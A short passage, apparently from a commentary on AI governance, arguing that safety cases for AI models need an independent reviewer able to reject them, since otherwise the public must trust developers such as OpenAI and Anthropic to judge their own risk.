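
Raman and colleagues favour making developers show that their models are safe, which requires someone who can reject an inadequate case. If OpenAI alone judged whether its safety case was extremely strong, the public would have to trust that judgement, much as it now has to trust Anthropic's judgement that a risk is "low".
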